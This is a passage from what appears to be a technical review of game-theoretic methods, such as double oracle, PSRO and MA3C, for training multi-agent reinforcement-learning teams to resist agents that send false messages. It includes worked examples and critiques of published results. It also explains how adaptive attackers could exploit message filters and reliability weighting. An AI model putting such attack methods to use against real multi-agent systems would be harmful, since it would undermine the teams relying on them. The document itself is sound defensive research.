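| 2 | B | 50% | 5.50 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 33% | 5.67 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 25% | 5.25 | 4 |
| 5 | A | 40% | 6.00 | 3 |
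| 7 | A | 57% | 5.14 | 3 |
| 12 | B | 33% | 5.67 | 4 |
| 20 | B | 35% | 5.75 | 4 |

The newest filter keeps switching between A and B and never improves. The record moves unevenly towards the equilibrium. It matches the equilibrium's 40 per cent exactly in round 5, by chance, and moves away again in round 6.

A defender that averaged over all its filters from the alternating race would have equal numbers of A and B, which guarantees only 5.5 however long the race goes on. To reach 6, each side also has to train against the other's average.

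Robinson proved that this works in every finite zero-sum game. After t rounds, the defender's record guarantees the team a return that is a lower bound on the value v, and the attacker's record limits the team to a return that is an upper bound. Both bounds converge to v. Her proof covers simultaneous and alternating updates, and alternating seemed to be faster in her numerical examples. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's procedure differed from the modern textbook version in this order of updating.

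Rock-paper-scissors shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works out the exact sequence of play when two players start identically and break ties in the same way. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. By Wang's formula, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times after 900 rounds, which is close to the equilibrium of one third each. Each then plays rock 61 times in a row, so an opponent who saw only the latest choices would easily beat either player.

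Convergence can be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the duality gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so cutting the gap tenfold would take about a hundred times as many rounds. Wang disproved this with a game in which each side has ten options and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). For k = 5, each side has 31 options, and cutting the gap tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

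Wang, and Abernethy and colleagues, designed these games to be slow, and a contest between filters and attacks may not resemble them. But each round here requires training a neural network, whereas a round of a small matrix game takes a fraction of a second. Robinson's theorem also assumes exact best responses, which training does not produce.

Moon warns that in some games with many equilibria, one player's record drifts among them forever. The guarantee still holds because all the equilibria are equally good. But a researcher who waits for the probabilities to stop changing might wait indefinitely, so the duality gap is a better signal of when to stop.

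Balduzzi and colleagues tested whether a longer memory helps when the players are neural networks. In one of their games, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent. Agents trained against an even mixture of all earlier agents did far better than an agent trained by self-play, which practises only against its latest version. The even mixture worked about as well as an equilibrium mixture of earlier agents.

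However, self-play did much better when Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents it had produced. It then slightly outperformed both other methods in Blotto, though it still came last in their second game. At least in Blotto, more of the benefit seems to come from keeping the old policies than from training against them. This would be good news for a team under attack, since storing old filters takes far fewer resources than training new ones.

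### When the attacker has aims of its own

All of this assumes that the attacker's gain is exactly the team's loss, which is not always true. Xue and colleagues penalise their attacker slightly for changing its messages, and the team gains nothing from that penalty, though it is too small to matter much. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent is a more serious exception.

How far the attacker's interests conflict with the team's depends on the task. In the coverage task, its lies mostly moved points from the others to itself, so the zero-sum model fits well. In path planning, the others lost far more than the attacker gained, and fewer lies could have left both sides better off.

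An equilibrium defence still earns at least v against a selfish agent if the game includes everything the agent can do. But the agent's motive can change whether the defender should be content with v.

Suppose the attacker in the invented example is selfish. Attack a earns it 4 points whichever filter is running, while attack b earns it 5 points against filter A and nothing against filter B. It prefers a as long as the defender plays A with probability below 0.8. If the defender publicly commits to playing A with probability 0.75, the attacker expects 4 points from a and 3.75 from b, so it chooses a, and the team averages 7.75.

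This outcome depends on the commitment. Without it, the defender would be tempted to play A every time once the agent was playing a, and the agent would then switch to b. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium has the defender playing A with probability 0.8 and the agent playing a with probability 0.5, and the team gets 6 again. So when interests are only partly opposed, the defender can gain by committing first. Fictitious play also becomes less dependable because, as Wang notes, it converges only in special cases outside zero-sum games.

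The defender gets the extra return only if it is right about the agent's objective. If the defender commits to 0.75 and the agent is malicious, the agent will play b and the team will average 4.25. Compared with the zero-sum mixture, the defender gains 1.75 points per episode if it has judged the agent correctly and loses 1.75 if it has not.

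## How is an equilibrium approximated when the policies are neural networks?

The invented game could be solved with a few lines of algebra because each side had only two options. Real filters and attacks are neural networks, and nobody can list all the possible networks. Practical methods therefore solve a small game that contains only the policies found so far, then use its solution to decide what to train next. R-MACRL, the defence that Xue and colleagues built on their message filter, works this way.

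### Double oracle

The idea comes from *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), in which a robot plans a route to stay out of view of hidden sensors placed by an adversary. There are too many routes to list, but finding the best one against a known mixture of sensor positions is an ordinary shortest-path problem. A routine that finds a best response is called an oracle, and the algorithm is called double oracle because it uses one for each side.

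For filters and attacks, the steps are:

1. Start with any one filter and any one attack.
2. Record the team return for every pairing of the filters and attacks found so far.
3. Find the equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each side may use only these policies.
4. Search all possible attacks for the one that does most harm to the defender's equilibrium mixture, and all possible filters for the one that does best against the attacker's.
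5. Add both to the table and go back to step 2. Stop when neither is new.

Step 3 is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The defender chooses probabilities x_i, which must be non-negative and sum to 1, to make w as large as possible subject to

Σ_i x_i U(ξ_j, ζ_i) ≥ w for every attack ξ_j in the table.

The largest possible w is the restricted value, the average return that the mixture guarantees against the attacks in the table.

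The invented game, starting from filter A and attack a, takes three rounds:

| Round | Filters | Attacks | Restricted value | Return after the attacker's best response | Return after the defender's best response | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | a | 9 | 3 | 9 | b |
| 2 | A | a, b | 3 | 3 | 8 | B |
| 3 | A, B | a, b | 6 | 6 | 6 | nothing |

The two best-response columns bound the game value. The defender's mixture earns at least the first number whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's mixture holds the team to at most the second. The bounds start at 3 and 9 and meet at 6 in round 3. Fictitious play guaranteed only 5.75 after 20 rounds.

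McMahan and colleagues prove that the algorithm always ends at an equilibrium if the game is finite and both oracles are exact. In each round the algorithm either adds a new policy or stops, and a finite game has only finitely many policies to add, so it must eventually stop. When neither oracle can improve on the policies in the table, neither side can gain by switching to any policy in the full game.

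In the worst case, the algorithm has to add every policy before it stops, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three options. In many games it needs far fewer. In one of the robot problems, the adversary could choose from 328 sensor placements, and the algorithm stopped after 47 rounds, having considered fewer than 50 of them. It took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole game at once.

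### When the search misses an attack

Suppose there is a third attack, c, that the attacker's search failed to find. It holds filter A to 2 and filter B to 5. The 40/60 mixture of A and B then earns

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8,

although the restricted game put its guaranteed return at 6. Nothing in the table of A, B, a and b would have warned the defender.

Once c is in the table, the defender can solve the game again. If it plays A with probability p, it gets 4 + 5p against a and 5 − 3p against c. Both equal 4.625 at p = 0.125. The attacker now has no reason to use b, which would leave the team with 7.375. The defender plays B in seven episodes out of eight, and the attacker mixes a and c in a ratio of 3 to 5.

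Now suppose that the defender's search finds a filter C that earns 6 against every attack:

| | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Filter B | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Filter C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Against the attacker's new mixture, A and B each earn 4.625 and C earns 6, so C is added to the table. The best defence is then to play C every time, which brings the value back to 6.

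The defender had no reason to add C before the search found the attack that C stops. Against an even mixture of a and b, all three filters earn 6, so C would have looked no better than the two filters the defender already had.

The restricted value went from 9 to 3, 6, 4.625 and back to 6. A new attack can only lower it and a new filter can only raise it, so at any point it may be above, below or, by coincidence, equal to the value of the full game. With all three filters and all three attacks, the value is 6, the same as in the two-by-two table. But the 40/60 mixture guarantees only 3.8, so its exploitability is 2.2. A restricted equilibrium can therefore overstate robustness even when its value is correct.

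### Training in place of exact search

No shortest-path algorithm exists for finding the worst false message. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact oracles with reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

To train a new filter, PSRO draws an attack from the attacker's current mixture at the start of each episode and uses it for the whole episode. None of these attacks is learning, so training the filter is an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used. PSRO trains a new attack in the same way, against filters drawn from the defender's mixture. It then simulates the new pairings, adds the results to the table and computes new mixtures.

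PSRO can draw opponents with any probabilities, and several earlier methods are special cases. Always drawing the opponent's latest policy gives the alternating race, drawing every policy with equal probability gives fictitious play, and drawing from the equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle.

Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may fail in situations that the mixture never produces. For example, when the attacker in the invented game was mixing a and c, training might have found a filter D that earns 6.5 against each of them and nothing against b. D would have earned more than C because the mixture no longer included b. The attacker would then have gone back to b, and the defender would have spent a round of training on a filter that doesn't work against it.

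They remedy this by giving every stored policy a minimum probability. If 40 per cent of the probability is spread evenly over the three attacks, b is used in at least 13 per cent of episodes. D then averages at most about 5.6, and C scores higher. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, a parallel version of PSRO came closest to equilibrium with the same 40 per cent setting.

The mixture used to train new policies can differ from the one the defender deploys. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as separate choices and uses an automated search to design both. A defender could train its filters against a wide range of attacks and still deploy the equilibrium mixture.

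PSRO did not reach equilibrium in the poker experiment. It improved faster at first than a neural version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues suspect this is because PSRO mixes whole policies, whereas fictitious play learns how to randomise in each situation. It may take very many whole policies to imitate a player that randomises at every decision. This may be less of a problem for the filter of Xue and colleagues, since its detector already flags each message with some probability.

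### When to stop

"Stop when neither best response is new" does not work for neural networks, because two training runs almost never produce identical weights. McMahan and colleagues suggest a more practical rule, which is to stop when the upper and lower bounds on the value are close enough together. Let x and y be the defender's and attacker's mixtures in the restricted equilibrium, and let ζ′ and ξ′ be the newly trained filter and attack. The measured gap between the bounds is

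U(y, ζ′) − U(ξ′, x).

With exact best responses, this would be the duality gap. But if training has not found the worst attack, the second term is too high, and if it has not found the best filter, the first term is too low. Both errors make the gap look smaller than it is. In round 3 of the invented game, if the attacker's training misses c, the measured gap is zero and the algorithm stops, even though the true gap is 2.2.

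If each trained policy were known to be within ε of a best response, the true gap could exceed the measured one by at most 2ε. Deep reinforcement learning provides no such bound, so Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, call the result of their own version an "empirical equilibrium".

A poor search for attacks is worse for a defender than a poor search for filters. A poor search for filters leaves the team with a weaker defence than it could have had, but any return it has correctly measured against the worst attack is still valid. A poor search for attacks makes the claimed return too high. A defender with a limited training budget therefore has good reason to use much of it to train the attacker.

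Frost and colleagues studied an easier version of this problem. In their game, attackers move along a graph towards flags while defenders try to intercept them. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, but a neural network learns which parts of the graph to hide from each of them, which changes how they act. The attackers have only three policies to choose from, so the algorithm always finds their true best response by checking all three.

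They stop when the restricted value has changed by less than a set amount and the attacker has added nothing new. A small run with one attacker, one defender and 12 locations shows why both conditions matter. The defence began with nothing hidden, and an evasive attacker captured the flag, so the value was one capture. The network then found a way to stop that attacker, but the attacker had added a second policy that took the shortest path to the flag, so the value stayed at one. A rule based only on the value would have ended the run there. In later rounds the value fell to 0.5 and then to zero.

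The number of captures cannot be negative, so the defence cannot improve on zero. The attacker's search was also exact, so Frost and colleagues could conclude that this run had reached a true equilibrium, provided the table was accurate. The guarantee covers only the three attacking policies. On larger maps with two attackers and random starting positions, the method roughly halved the average number of captures for one defensive rule, from 1.30 to 0.60 on one map and from 1.40 to 0.65 on another. In some of those trials the method found no improvement, and Frost and colleagues could not always tell whether none existed or the network had failed to find one.

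When the attacker can send false messages, its policies are harder to search than the team's. A list of three policies cannot cover everything a malicious car might send, so the team cannot confirm its guarantee this way.

### What each round costs

Each round requires two new training runs, one for each side. Frost and colleagues retrained their network from scratch every time, for up to a million steps. Lanctot and colleagues point out that training from scratch wastes effort, because each new policy may have to relearn the same basic behaviour.

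The table grows faster than the number of training runs. With k filters and k attacks, it has k² entries, and adding one of each requires another 2k + 1. Starting from one filter and one attack, 20 rounds take 40 training runs and produce a table with 441 entries.

Every entry is an average over simulated episodes, so it contains some error. Suppose a pairing causes a collision in one junction episode out of ten. Each collision subtracts 10 points, so the return varies by about 3 points from one episode to the next, and an average over 16 episodes is typically off by about 0.75. Errors of this size can shift the mixture towards filters that scored well by chance. Frost and colleagues used 20 games per entry, then ran another 100 for each policy in the final defence after the algorithm had finished.

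Running the rounds in parallel saves time. In the parallel version by Lanctot and colleagues, a fixed number of policies train at once, and each updates its own mixture as it goes, so there is no table to fill in. However, each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of its opponents. More recent work tries to make PSRO itself more efficient. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the simulated games, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train best responses on less experience.

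### R-MACRL compared with a single filter

R-MACRL applies PSRO to the message filter and its attacker. Each side trains with the same objective as in the earlier experiments, but against an opponent drawn from a mixture. After each round, Xue and colleagues estimate the missing returns and solve the restricted game. They repeat this until the process converges or reaches a preset number of rounds, and the output is a mixture of filters.

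The baseline is a single filter trained against a single attacker. The table shows the team return, where higher is better, with 95 per cent margins over five training runs. The last six rows, with two malicious agents, combine results from the published paper and a longer version.

| Team and task | Malicious agents | R-MACRL | Single filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, easier hunting game | 1 | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 |
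| CommNet, harder hunting game | 1 | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 |
| TarMAC, easy junction | 1 | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 |
| TarMAC, hard junction | 1 | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 |
| NDQ, three Banelings | 1 | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 |
| NDQ, Overseer and two Roaches | 1 | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 |
| NDQ, four Banelings | 2 | 15.86 ± 0.08 | 15.50 ± 0.29 |
| NDQ, Overseer and three Roaches | 2 | 18.39 ± 0.80 | 17.03 ± 0.53 |
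| CommNet, easier hunting game | 2 | 41.64 ± 1.90 | 41.25 ± 1.21 |
| CommNet, harder hunting game | 2 | 36.83 ± 1.71 | 35.27 ± 0.66 |
| TarMAC, easy junction | 2 | −0.70 ± 0.00 | −0.80 ± 0.00 |
| TarMAC, hard junction | 2 | −0.90 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 0.00 |

R-MACRL achieves a higher return in every row, but the gains are small. With one malicious agent, it improves the return by between 2 and 11 per cent, and the margins of error never overlap. With two, they overlap in both hunting games and slightly in the Baneling task. Some margins are exactly zero, which is odd because the prey in the hunting game move at random, so five training runs should not all give the same return.

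An earlier version of the paper also gives success rates for the best-response filters. At the junction, they succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time on the easy map and 93.4 on the hard one, compared with 96.4 and 93.2 for the single filter in the earlier tests. In StarCraft, their win rates were 66 and 58 per cent, compared with about 60 and 55. These differences are small too, and the 58 per cent figure has a margin of 9 points.

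It is hard to say what share of the damage R-MACRL prevents, because the results are not all on the same scale. Judging from the original attack results, the hunting teams earned about 38 and 30 points before they were attacked. Yet the table lists higher scores, 41.75 and 35.38, for the defended teams under attack. In the junction task, one malicious car leaves the team with −4.08 or −9.33 points, but two leave it with −0.70 or −0.90. A second attacker is unlikely to help the team, so these figures must come from different calculations.

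The earlier version, which contains most of the same single-attacker figures, explains how Xue and colleagues calculated them. For R-MACRL, they measured the best-response filter against the attacks from R-MACRL's own training, weighted by the attacker's mixture. For the single filter, they used only one attack. The two columns therefore seem to report results against different opponents, which could favour either method. R-MACRL's attacks were trained against filters and may have been harder to stop, but its filter was also trained on those attacks.

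If this description is right, the R-MACRL figure is an upper bound, not a guaranteed return. In double oracle, the return of the defender's best response to the attacker's mixture is the upper bound, and the guaranteed return is the lower bound. In the invented game, when the attacker's search had missed c, the upper bound was 6 and the lower bound was 3.8. The published paper describes the R-MACRL defender as a mixture instead of a single best response, so the calculation may have changed between versions, but the figures did not.

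The obvious way to test the finished mixture is to freeze it and train a new attacker against it. The published paper reports such a test only for the single filter. The earlier version describes a similar experiment in which the attacker trained against filters sampled from the defender's set. The attacker still learned effective attacks, though it needed more experience than without a defence. Neither version appears to report how far a new attacker can lower the return of the finished mixture.

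This omission is surprising, because R-MACRL trains an attacker against the current mixture in every round, and the return at the end of that training estimates what the mixture guarantees. Reporting it for the final round would have required at most one more training run. Without it, we can't tell whether the mixture holds up well against new attacks or fails as badly as the single filter did.

It is also unclear whether the equilibrium produced the gains. R-MACRL trains several filters against several attacks, while the single filter trains against one. A single filter trained for just as long on varied attacks might have done as well. An even mixture of R-MACRL's own filters might have too, since most of the benefit in Balduzzi and colleagues' Blotto experiment seemed to come from keeping old policies.

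### Later uses of PSRO for robust policies

More recent studies have applied PSRO to other kinds of opponents. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains defenders for a simulated computer-security game and reports that they can respond to an extended set of evolving attackers. This is closer to the test that R-MACRL lacks. In *COvolve* (2026), the opponent is the environment. Language models write both the policies and the environments that challenge them, and the two play a zero-sum game.

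*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) identifies a weakness that better training would not fix. An equilibrium is computed with the probabilities of chance events fixed, so its guarantee no longer holds if the opponent can influence them. Xue and colleagues, for instance, pick the malicious agent at random. In the StarCraft task with one Overseer and two Roaches, this selects the Overseer, the team's only scout, only a third of the time, but a real attacker could target it every time.

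## What other ways are there to train against an attacker that keeps adapting?

PSRO requires a lot of computation, and the published results for R-MACRL do not show how well its finished defence works against a newly trained attacker. Other researchers have looked for less computationally demanding ways to prepare for an attacker that adapts. The table compares five of these methods by the attackers they use in training and in the final test.

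| Method | Attackers in training | Attackers in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Timescale separation | One that learns much faster than the defender | A new one, trained against the finished defence |
| MA3C | An evolving population | New ones, but trained against an unnamed team |
| Active defence | Two fixed kinds | Four other fixed kinds |
| Decentralisation-oriented training | One that blocks the most important channels | Learned and random, with retraining left unclear |
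| Interaction-breaking training | One that cuts groups of agents off from each other | Several kinds, with new random seeds |

Only timescale separation clearly comes with the test that R-MACRL lacks, and that experiment is about an opponent's movements, not its messages.

### Letting the attacker learn faster

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, study an attacker that takes over another agent in the victim's environment and uses its actions to lower the victim's return. The attacker may have only partial control. At each step the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

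π = (1 − ε) π_normal + ε π_attack.

They train the defender in two ways. In the first, the attacker finds a full best response in every round, and the defender then takes one small step towards a policy that does better against it. In the second, which needs less computation, both sides take one step per round, but the attacker's steps are much larger, so it stays close to a best response while the defender changes slowly. This difference in speed is called timescale separation.

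The invented game from the earlier sections shows why small steps help. If the defender plays filter A with probability p, the team earns 4 + 5p against attack a and 8 − 5p against attack b. Suppose p starts at 1 and the defender changes it by 0.08 per round. The attacker's best choice is b at first, so the defender lowers p, reaching 0.44 after seven rounds and 0.36 after eight. The attacker's best choice is then a, so the defender raises p back to 0.44. From then on, p alternates between these two values, and both guarantee the team 5.8, close to the game value of 6. If the defender had jumped to a full best response each round, it would have kept switching between A and B, as in the alternating race.

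Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on rock-paper-scissors. They tried four procedures in which both sides learn at the same speed, using either small steps or full best responses and updating either together or in turn. None reached low exploitability. But exploitability fell almost to zero when the attacker used full best responses and the defender took small steps.

They also prove a general result. If π_t is the defender's policy in round t and v is the game value, then after enough rounds T,

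(1/T) Σ_t [ v − min_ξ U(ξ, π_t) ] ≤ δ.

The expression in square brackets is the exploitability of π_t, so the average exploitability is at most δ. With full best responses, the number of rounds grows as 1/δ², so making δ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The version that needs less computation also converges in polynomial time, but its learning rates scale as δ⁸ for the defender and δ⁴ for the attacker, so halving δ makes the defender's steps 256 times smaller.

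The guarantee covers the average policy, not necessarily the last one, so the algorithm ends by drawing one of the defender's past policies at random. This draw does not have to stay secret, unlike the one in the 40/60 mixture of two filters, because the formula already includes the attacker's best response to each policy separately. The defender only has to keep its moment-to-moment choices unpredictable.

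The theorem holds only if the game has finitely many states and actions, and each side stores a separate probability for every action in every state instead of using a neural network. Episodes must also sometimes start in the states that turn out to matter, because the number of rounds depends on the ratio of how often play visits each state to how often an episode begins there. This ratio is unbounded for a state that play reaches but no episode starts in. At the junction, some episodes would have to begin with cars already about to cross.

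The theorem's most serious condition for communicating teams is that both players see the full state. A false message could count as one of the attacker's actions, but agents send messages because none of them sees the full state. A message filter could still learn more slowly than its attacker, but the theorem would not guarantee the result.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a tiny card game in which a computer can find exact best responses, and on RoboSumo, in which two simulated multi-legged robots wrestle. In poker, full best responses gave the lowest exploitability, and a large enough difference in learning rates came close. In RoboSumo, they trained the defender for 30 million steps, froze it, and trained a new PPO attacker against it for 20 million. This attacker did worse against the two-speed defender than against defenders from equal-speed training, self-play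 or fictitious play.

They also varied how much control the attacker had. In the table, a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a lower score means a better defence.

| Defender | Attacker's score, ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Trained for ε = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Trained for ε = 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Trained for ε = 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

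The robots in Liu and colleagues' contests are identical, so an attacker with full control could score 0.5 on average by copying the defender's policy. No defence can keep the best attack below that. The last defence holds the PPO attacker to exactly 0.50, so either it is close to perfect or the attacker missed a better attack. This score is easier to interpret than most robustness figures because the limit is known.

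Liu and colleagues give no score without an attack, but the first column suggests how much heavy preparation reduces performance when the threat is small. Against a weak attacker, the defence trained for full control concedes 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the defence trained for a weak attacker. Preparing too little does more harm, as the defence trained for ε = 0.3 concedes 0.71 to an attacker with full control.

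Partial control may also limit an attacker less than it seems to. Liu and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, an attack can change the victim's return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε. The return itself cannot exceed 100 at that discount factor, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

### Evolving a population of attackers

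*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents MA3C, a method that deals with messages. It trains a team of agents against 20 attackers that keep evolving.

Each of these attackers can alter every message in the team. With N agents there are N(N − 1) channels, or 90 for ten cars, and a single network that controls all of them is hard to train. Yuan and colleagues therefore split the attacker into N parts, one for each sender. Each part receives its sender's observations and alters the N − 1 messages that sender transmits. All the parts receive the team's reward with the sign reversed, so they form a cooperative team that ordinary multi-agent methods can train. In two tasks, this divided attacker did more damage than one network that controlled every channel.

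Yuan and colleagues' attacker reaches more channels than the single compromised agent of Xue and colleagues, but they limit how much it can change each message. In most tasks, the absolute changes to a message's components must add up to a preset amount.

A population helps only if its members differ. Suppose 15 of the 20 attackers use attack a from the invented game and the other five use attack b. Against a randomly drawn attacker, filter A earns 7.5 on average and filter B earns 5. The team would choose A, even though A earns only 3 against attack b.

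Yuan and colleagues compare attackers by what the team does under attack rather than by the messages. They record ten episodes for each attacker, and a neural network condenses them into a short list of numbers that serves as the attacker's signature. They train this network so that the signature helps predict what the team will do next. Two attackers that alter messages differently but cause the same mistakes should therefore have similar signatures.

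In each update, a quarter of the attackers train a little longer against the latest version of the team. If an updated attacker's signature is far enough from every other in the population, it replaces the oldest attacker. Otherwise it competes with its nearest neighbour, and the stronger of the two stays. After ten updates, the team trains again, meeting one randomly chosen attacker per episode. The cycle repeats between 6 and 30 times, depending on the task.

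PSRO would weight the attackers by their equilibrium probabilities, whereas MA3C weights them equally. The team therefore maximises its average return over the population, which may be well above its return against the strongest attacker. MA3C also discards old attackers, so the team could lose its defence against those it dropped long ago.

The next table shows the percentage of episodes in which the team succeeded. In Hallway, agents must reach a goal at the same moment from different corridors. In Gold Panner, the one agent that sees the gold has to guide the others to it. "Ordinary" teams trained without attacks. "Single attacker" teams trained against one attacker and a stored pool of its earlier versions.

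| Task | Ordinary, no attack | MA3C, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Single attacker, attacked | MA3C without the diversity rule, attacked | MA3C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 100 | 94 | 9 | 63 | 57 | 91 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 100 | 97 | 0 | 88 | 96 | 98 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and two Roaches | 81 | 86 | 26 | 28 | 54 | 67 |
| StarCraft, Overseer and ten Banelings | 63 | 62 | 57 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
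| Gold Panner, four regions | 88 | 87 | 38 | 81 | 68 | 81 |
| Gold Panner, nine regions | 82 | 82 | 30 | 76 | 71 | 76 |

When nobody attacks, MA3C loses at most 6 points, and in one StarCraft task it gains 5. Training against a single attacker was much riskier. Without an attack, those teams succeeded only 52 per cent of the time in one Hallway task and 67 per cent in the other, and the results varied so widely that some training runs must have failed almost completely.

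The evidence that training against a population of attackers works better than training against one is mixed. MA3C does far better than the single-attacker method in the first StarCraft task, where one of the learned attacks sent the Roaches towards a false enemy position. In the Baneling task, even an ordinary team loses only 6 points under attack, so any defence has little to recover. In Gold Panner, the two methods have the same averages and spread on both maps, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

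Yuan and colleagues tested the team against new attackers. They evolved another population, took four attackers from each of five stages of its training, and averaged the team's results against all 20. But they do not say which team these attackers had trained against. The average also includes attackers from the first stage, which had hardly learned anything, and does not show how much damage the strongest attacker did.

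The learned attackers seem to have been far from a best response to the MA3C team. With three corridors, that team succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes against them but only 79 per cent against random noise. The noise result varies widely between runs, but an attacker trained against this team should have learned to do at least as much harm as noise. Against the ordinary team, the learned attackers cut success to zero, while noise left it at 53 per cent. So the MA3C result is good evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attackers but weak evidence of robustness to an attacker that retrains.

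MA3C is also slow to train. On the smaller Gold Panner map, training took about five days, compared with 30 hours for the single-attacker method and nine hours for an ordinary team. A population of five worked about as well as one of 20 on this map, so some of the training time may be avoidable.

### Judging each message before using it

The filter of Xue and colleagues is designed to restore the honest message. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* argues that this is often impractical, because a useful message contains information the receiver lacks. Its system, ADMAC, leaves messages unchanged but gives doubtful ones less influence. A receiver judges messages using its own observations and memory. For instance, an agent that has already searched a location and found nothing can distrust a report that the target is there.

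ADMAC first has to separate the influence of each message from everything else. The agent gives every available action k a score,

v_k = b_k + Σ_j w_j g_k(o, m_j),

and chooses action k with a probability proportional to e^(v_k). Here b_k is the score based on the agent's own observations and memory, and g_k is what message m_j adds to it, given the current observation o. The weight w_j, between 0 and 1, is the estimated reliability of the message.

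Suppose a car at the junction gives "gas" a score of 1 and "brake" a score of 0, based on what it can see. A message adds 3 to "brake". If the message has full weight, the car brakes with a probability of 88 per cent. If the weight is 0.1, the probability is 33 per cent, not much higher than the 27 per cent without the message. In a network that mixes all the messages before processing them, no single weight would have such a predictable effect.

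ADMAC first trains the team on its task without any attacks. It then creates about 300,000 examples, some with honest messages, some with random ones, and some with messages calculated from the network's gradients to do harm. It labels a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have chosen without an attack. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict these labels.

Each message is labelled by whether it points to the right action, regardless of whether an attacker altered it, so an honest but misleading message counts as unreliable. The estimator therefore depends less on the style of the attacks than Xue and colleagues' detector, which learns to recognise altered messages. But the estimator still learns only from the kinds of message in its training data.

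The test uses four other attacks. One adds noise, one picks the most harmful of ten random messages, and two use gradients differently from the training attack. The tasks are to collect food, find prey and hunt treasure, and the score is the number of steps the team needs. ADMAC had better overall results than TarMAC, ordinary adversarial training and a defence that relies on agreement between messages. Ordinary adversarial training also helped against strong attacks, although Sun and colleagues report experiments in which it failed.

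ADMAC seems to lose little performance when there is no attack. Its scoring rule did not slow the team down, and in the prey task the team finished faster than with TarMAC. With ordinary adversarial training, the team was slightly slower than with TarMAC when nobody attacked.

The four test attacks are new to the estimator, but none of them learns over many episodes. The three designed to do harm try to make the best action less likely at the current step, which may not hurt the team most in the end. An attacker that trained against ADMAC would look for messages with a large w_j × g_k. A message with a weight of 0.2 that adds 20 to a score has more influence than one with a weight of 0.9 that adds 3. The attacker could also lie mainly about places the receiver has not seen, and the paper concedes that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information.

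In another experiment, a hypothetical estimator that never misjudged a message did even better. This supports the choice of labels and suggests that most of the remaining harm comes from classification errors, which an adaptive attacker would exploit.

### Training the team to depend less on any one link

A team can also learn to manage without its most important channels. In Ma and colleagues' decentralisation-oriented training, an adversary learns which channels the team relies on most and blocks them. The team trains under these blockages and has to find other ways to share what its members need to know.

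Suppose a team of four gets 70 per cent of its useful information from one scout and 10 per cent from each of the others. If a liar does harm in proportion to the team's reliance on it, an attacker that takes over the scout does 70 units of harm. If the team relied on all four members equally, an attacker could do at most 25. The average harm from a randomly chosen member is 25 in both cases, so an experiment that picks the malicious agent at random, as Xue and colleagues do, could entirely miss the benefit of equal reliance.

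Practice with blocked messages teaches the team to use other sources, but not necessarily to notice when a message that arrives is false. Training also cannot give the rest of the team information that only one agent has, such as the Overseer's view of the enemy. The learned attack in Ma and colleagues' tests was well short of a best response, so even a good result against it would be little evidence that the team could withstand a determined attacker.

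Agents also coordinate by observing each other, so coordination can break down even without messages. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBAL, a framework that trains teams to cope with this by attacking their observations and actions instead of messages. At the start of each episode, IBAL randomly divides the team into two groups, the smaller containing at most half the agents. It then hides from each group the parts of its observations that reveal most about the other. Sometimes it also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that are as unrelated as possible to what the larger group is doing.

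IBAL measures these connections by conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z),

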